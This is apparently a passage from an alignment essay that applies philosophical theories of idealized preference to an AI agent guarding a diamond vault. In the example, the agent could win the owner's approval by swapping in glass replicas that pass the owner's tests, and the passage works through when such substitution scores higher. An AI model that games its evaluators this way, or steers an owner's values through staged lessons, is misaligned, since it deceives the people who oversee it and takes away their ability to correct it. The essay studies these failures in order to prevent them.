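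Carlsmith imagines meeting a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, computing something he has no concept for. It admits that the result probably isn't conscious, but tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, he would agree if he went through the process that produced this being. He still can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or just become an alien.

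### The case for idealizing

What people actually want is often a poor guide to what is good for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want what would be good for them, as when someone who would love pineapple has no wish to try it.

David Enoch objects that people who think attitudes create value have no good reason to idealize them. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a fresh battery wouldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if the owner's attitudes determine what a stone is worth to them, it isn't obvious why informed attitudes should count for more than uninformed ones.

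Sobel answers that the idealization does aim at an independent fact, but that this fact is what the option would really be like, not its value. In a careful taste test, people cleanse their palates between ice creams so that they taste each flavour accurately, and nobody has to assume which one they ought to prefer. A want that rests on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a want for the thing as it is. Enoch rejected this defence in his reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

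Sobel's argument works well for the vault, where it gives the agent a reason to ask what the owner would say if they knew the stone was glass. However, it supports only giving the judge better information about the options. It doesn't show why the judge should also be calm, impartial or consistent.

Carlsmith lists eight cases that people use to motivate idealization. Only one is simply a case of false belief about the world, in which a person cares about a robot that they mistake for a conscious puppy. The others require some way to choose which of a person's attitudes should prevail. For instance, Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and also wishes she didn't want this. Learning more facts about the co-worker might not settle which desire she should give up.

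Sobel discusses a more cautious view, due to Donald Hubin, on which what people actually want for its own sake has authority, and information serves only to find out what would satisfy those wants. If an owner wants a diamond for its own sake and the stone is glass, they don't have what they want, and the agent can tell this without considering a hypothetical owner. But the agent still has to know that the owner wants a diamond for its own sake, and not a stone that sparkles.

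### Stating the conditions

Suppose the designers make c concrete by having the owner judge after a jeweller has scratched the stone to test its hardness. A glass stone with a thin coat of diamond may pass. If the designers add an X-ray, the agent can look for a replica that passes both tests. In Wen and colleagues' study, even evaluators who could run and test programs accepted many incorrect ones.

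Instead of listing tests, the designers could stipulate that the owner knows what the stone is made of. The agent would supply this fact from its own model, so no replica that the model recognizes could fool this hypothetical owner. But learning facts can change a person's values, and the change may not be an improvement. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist would call this effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. If c includes reading everything, the hypothetical owner will have read this novel.

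Carlsmith discusses one test, which is to distrust a method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its message. The test excludes an orator who could convince people of anything. But it also counts against ordinary attachments, since people tend to love whichever town they grew up in. And it doesn't exclude the novel, which may work because of what it says.

The designers could rule out all bad changes by defining c as whatever conditions produce the right verdict. That definition violates Wright's substantiality condition, and the agent could apply it only if it already knew what glass was worth.

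Less obvious wording can have the same effect. Asking for an "unbiased" judge presupposes a standard for calling an attitude a bias, and if judgments are supposed to create value, no independent standard exists. An agent that tries to use Michael Smith's conditions faces a similar problem, because it has to know which principles of reason are valid, including principles that lead from facts to values. Smith accepts that there may be no such principles. In that case, either every claim that an act is right would strictly be false, or people would have to revise what they mean by "right".

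People could instead choose their own conditions, but Carlsmith objects that a person may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value. They may also choose badly, for example by picking a process that locks in their present mistakes. Asking which process they would choose if idealized only raises the question of how to idealize them for that choice.

The resulting person's endorsement of the process is also not enough. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could sincerely endorse the brainwashing because it led them to value paperclips. Adding more checking has no natural stopping point. If c is ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, one can ask why it isn't a hundred copies, or a billion years.

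### Comparing lives and trusting the adviser

An agent that affects more than a vault may have to compare whole lives. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that no adviser could be informed enough to do this. Suppose the adviser learns what each life is like by living them one after another. After living through many first kisses, the adviser can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anyone would.

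The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but the verdicts reached at different stages might then conflict. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument and replies that it assumes an adviser who must never make a mistake, a standard that probably no moral theory can meet. A reader of that post suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. An agent's utilities for some outcomes would then have no definite order. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theory of well-being, although he didn't think his earlier objection had gone away.

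In a review of Connie Rosati's work, Norlin (1995) describes a related problem she raises about the adviser's personality. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy for others takes a different sort of person from fully appreciating a life of determined insensitivity. An adviser who could do both might have no stable personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that the objection applies to definitions that require full information, and that a definition could instead require only the information a person can take in.

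That change makes c easier to specify but limits what the judge can correct. An owner who can understand "this stone is glass" can judge the replica. If a fake differs from the real thing only in physical terms that the owner can't learn, even the owner's best-informed judgment may treat the two alike.

Rosati also doubts that the adviser has any authority over the person it advises. Suppose someone points out their friends' faults and doesn't care how the friends feel. Their adviser needs empathy to understand the harm, and may then want them to stop. But the person lacks empathy, so the adviser's wish may not give them a reason to stop. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it.

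Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted. Sobel thinks people often accept such advice. For example, visitors ask locals which restaurants are good, and don't find the answer alien just because they had no prior wish to eat there. But this is an easy case because the visitor already wants a good meal, while the dispute is about advisers who want something else.

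Rosati further objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, although someone may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers by counting a person's ideals among their motives. The careless friend might already wish to be kinder, which would give the empathetic adviser some authority. This answer doesn't help if the friend has no such wish.

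### When reflection doesn't converge

People could learn all the facts and still disagree. This is a problem for a theory that defines value by what "we" would approve of under ideal conditions. If everyone has to approve, very little may have value. If each person's response counts separately, there may be only value for Anna and value for Ben, so Anna and Ben seem to be talking about different things when they argue.

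The philosopher Andy Egan offers a relativist solution. On his view, someone who calls a blue wall valuable takes themselves to have a certain property, roughly that of being disposed to value the wall under ideal conditions. Anna may have this property when Ben doesn't, but they can still consider the same thought and disagree about whether to accept it. This explains how they can argue about a common subject, but it doesn't settle which colour an agent should paint the wall.

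Michael Smith thinks moral claims presuppose more agreement than this. A citizen of Leningrad who loves the city because they grew up there doesn't think a Berliner is mistaken to love Berlin. But someone who cares about justice thinks a person who cares only for themselves is making a mistake. Smith argues that this judgment makes sense only if there are reasons that would persuade any rational being. His argument concerns what moral claims presuppose, so it doesn't show that people would actually agree.

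Coherent extrapolated volition deals with disagreement by acting only where most people's extrapolated wants agree. Nearly everyone might agree that nobody should be turned into paperclips, while differing on much else. LessWrong lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. It also notes that Yudkowsky considered the 2004 text obsolete almost immediately. In the vault, the agent could leave the disputed wall alone and refuse to swap the diamond for glass, but if the wall is blue, leaving it alone still favours Anna.

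One person's reflection can also lead to different judgments. Suppose an owner approves only of glass if they read about diamond mines before learning how people make replicas, and only of diamond if they learn these things in the other order. If c allows either order with equal probability, the agent predicts a 50% chance of approval for each stone. Diamond and glass then share a cell, just as they did when the owner couldn't tell them apart. Predicting a separate verdict for each order puts the stones in different cells but gives them opposite values.

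Carlsmith suggests that a person's possible idealized selves may not need to converge completely. Few of them are likely to want as much helium as possible, or to eat as many bricks as they can, so they may agree on a lot even if some questions stay open. Some choices also don't depend on an exact answer. If a diamond is worth 1, the plan that keeps it with probability 0.9 is better than getting glass for certain whenever glass is worth less than 0.9. The agent could safely choose that plan if glass were worth 0 under one form of reflection and 0.6 under another.

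### Predicting judgments nobody has made

An agent never observes a fully idealized judgment, so it must extrapolate from judges who are only somewhat better informed. Suppose the owner starts out 90% sure that any stone in the vault is a diamond, then sees the result of a test whose accuracy they know. They update by Bayes' rule and judge the stone by its expected value, with a diamond worth 1 and glass worth 0. The last two columns show the earlier plans' scores based on these average judgments.

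| Accuracy of the test | Average judgment of a diamond | Average judgment of a replica | Plan that probably keeps the diamond | Plan that substitutes glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

A test with 70% accuracy is enough to put diamond and glass in different exact cells, but an agent that used the resulting judgments as utilities would still substitute glass. It would choose the better plan only if the test's accuracy exceeded about 73%. A small improvement in c can therefore reveal a distinction long before the judgments give the two sides the right values.

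Simple extrapolation also does badly. The correct answer for a perfectly informed owner is 0, but a straight line through the replica's judgments at 50% and 70% accuracy predicts 0.76, and a line through those at 70% and 90% predicts 0.40. An agent with an accurate belief model could do better, because it could infer from the owner's reactions to the two test results that the owner values only diamonds.

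That method corrects mistaken beliefs about the stone while holding the owner's values fixed. Idealization is often supposed to change values as well. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Cindy, tries to increase average well-being but would switch to total well-being if she understood what her view implied. To predict that switch, an agent needs a model of how she responds to arguments. Data on people who have heard a few of the arguments may not help much in predicting the judgments of someone who has heard them all.

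Harris and colleagues found in their addition experiment that language models can extrapolate to better judges to some extent. But unlike with addition, researchers have no known correct answers for checking a model's extrapolation to idealized values.

Even a correct prediction may not give people everything they want from reflection. Svavarsdóttir describes two ways to understand someone who asks whether their commitments are worthwhile. They may want only the right answer, in which case an oracle could save them trouble by supplying it. Or they may want to go through the thinking and feeling for themselves, in which case the oracle would spoil the process, as naming the murderer on the first page spoils a thriller. She suggests that defenders of dispositional theories should prefer the second interpretation. An agent that predicts people's idealized judgments and acts on them is in the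 same position as the oracle.

When the agent expects that the owner would judge an outcome differently if informed, it can often just inform them. If it explains that the stone is glass and asks again, it gets a real judgment instead of a hypothetical one, and can record it and compare it with its prediction. The owner also gets the chance to object before the diamond is gone. This takes time and attention, so the agent can't do it for every outcome it considers, but it could do so for important choices and a random sample of the rest.

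The agent could teach the owner facts they can't yet understand in stages, asking for approval before each stage. But if the owner accepts any revision that moves the value of glass by at most 0.05, twenty revisions can take it from 0 to 1, a result they might have refused at the start. Requiring the owner to approve the end point before the lessons begin would prevent this, but it would also block any lesson whose value they could appreciate only after learning it.
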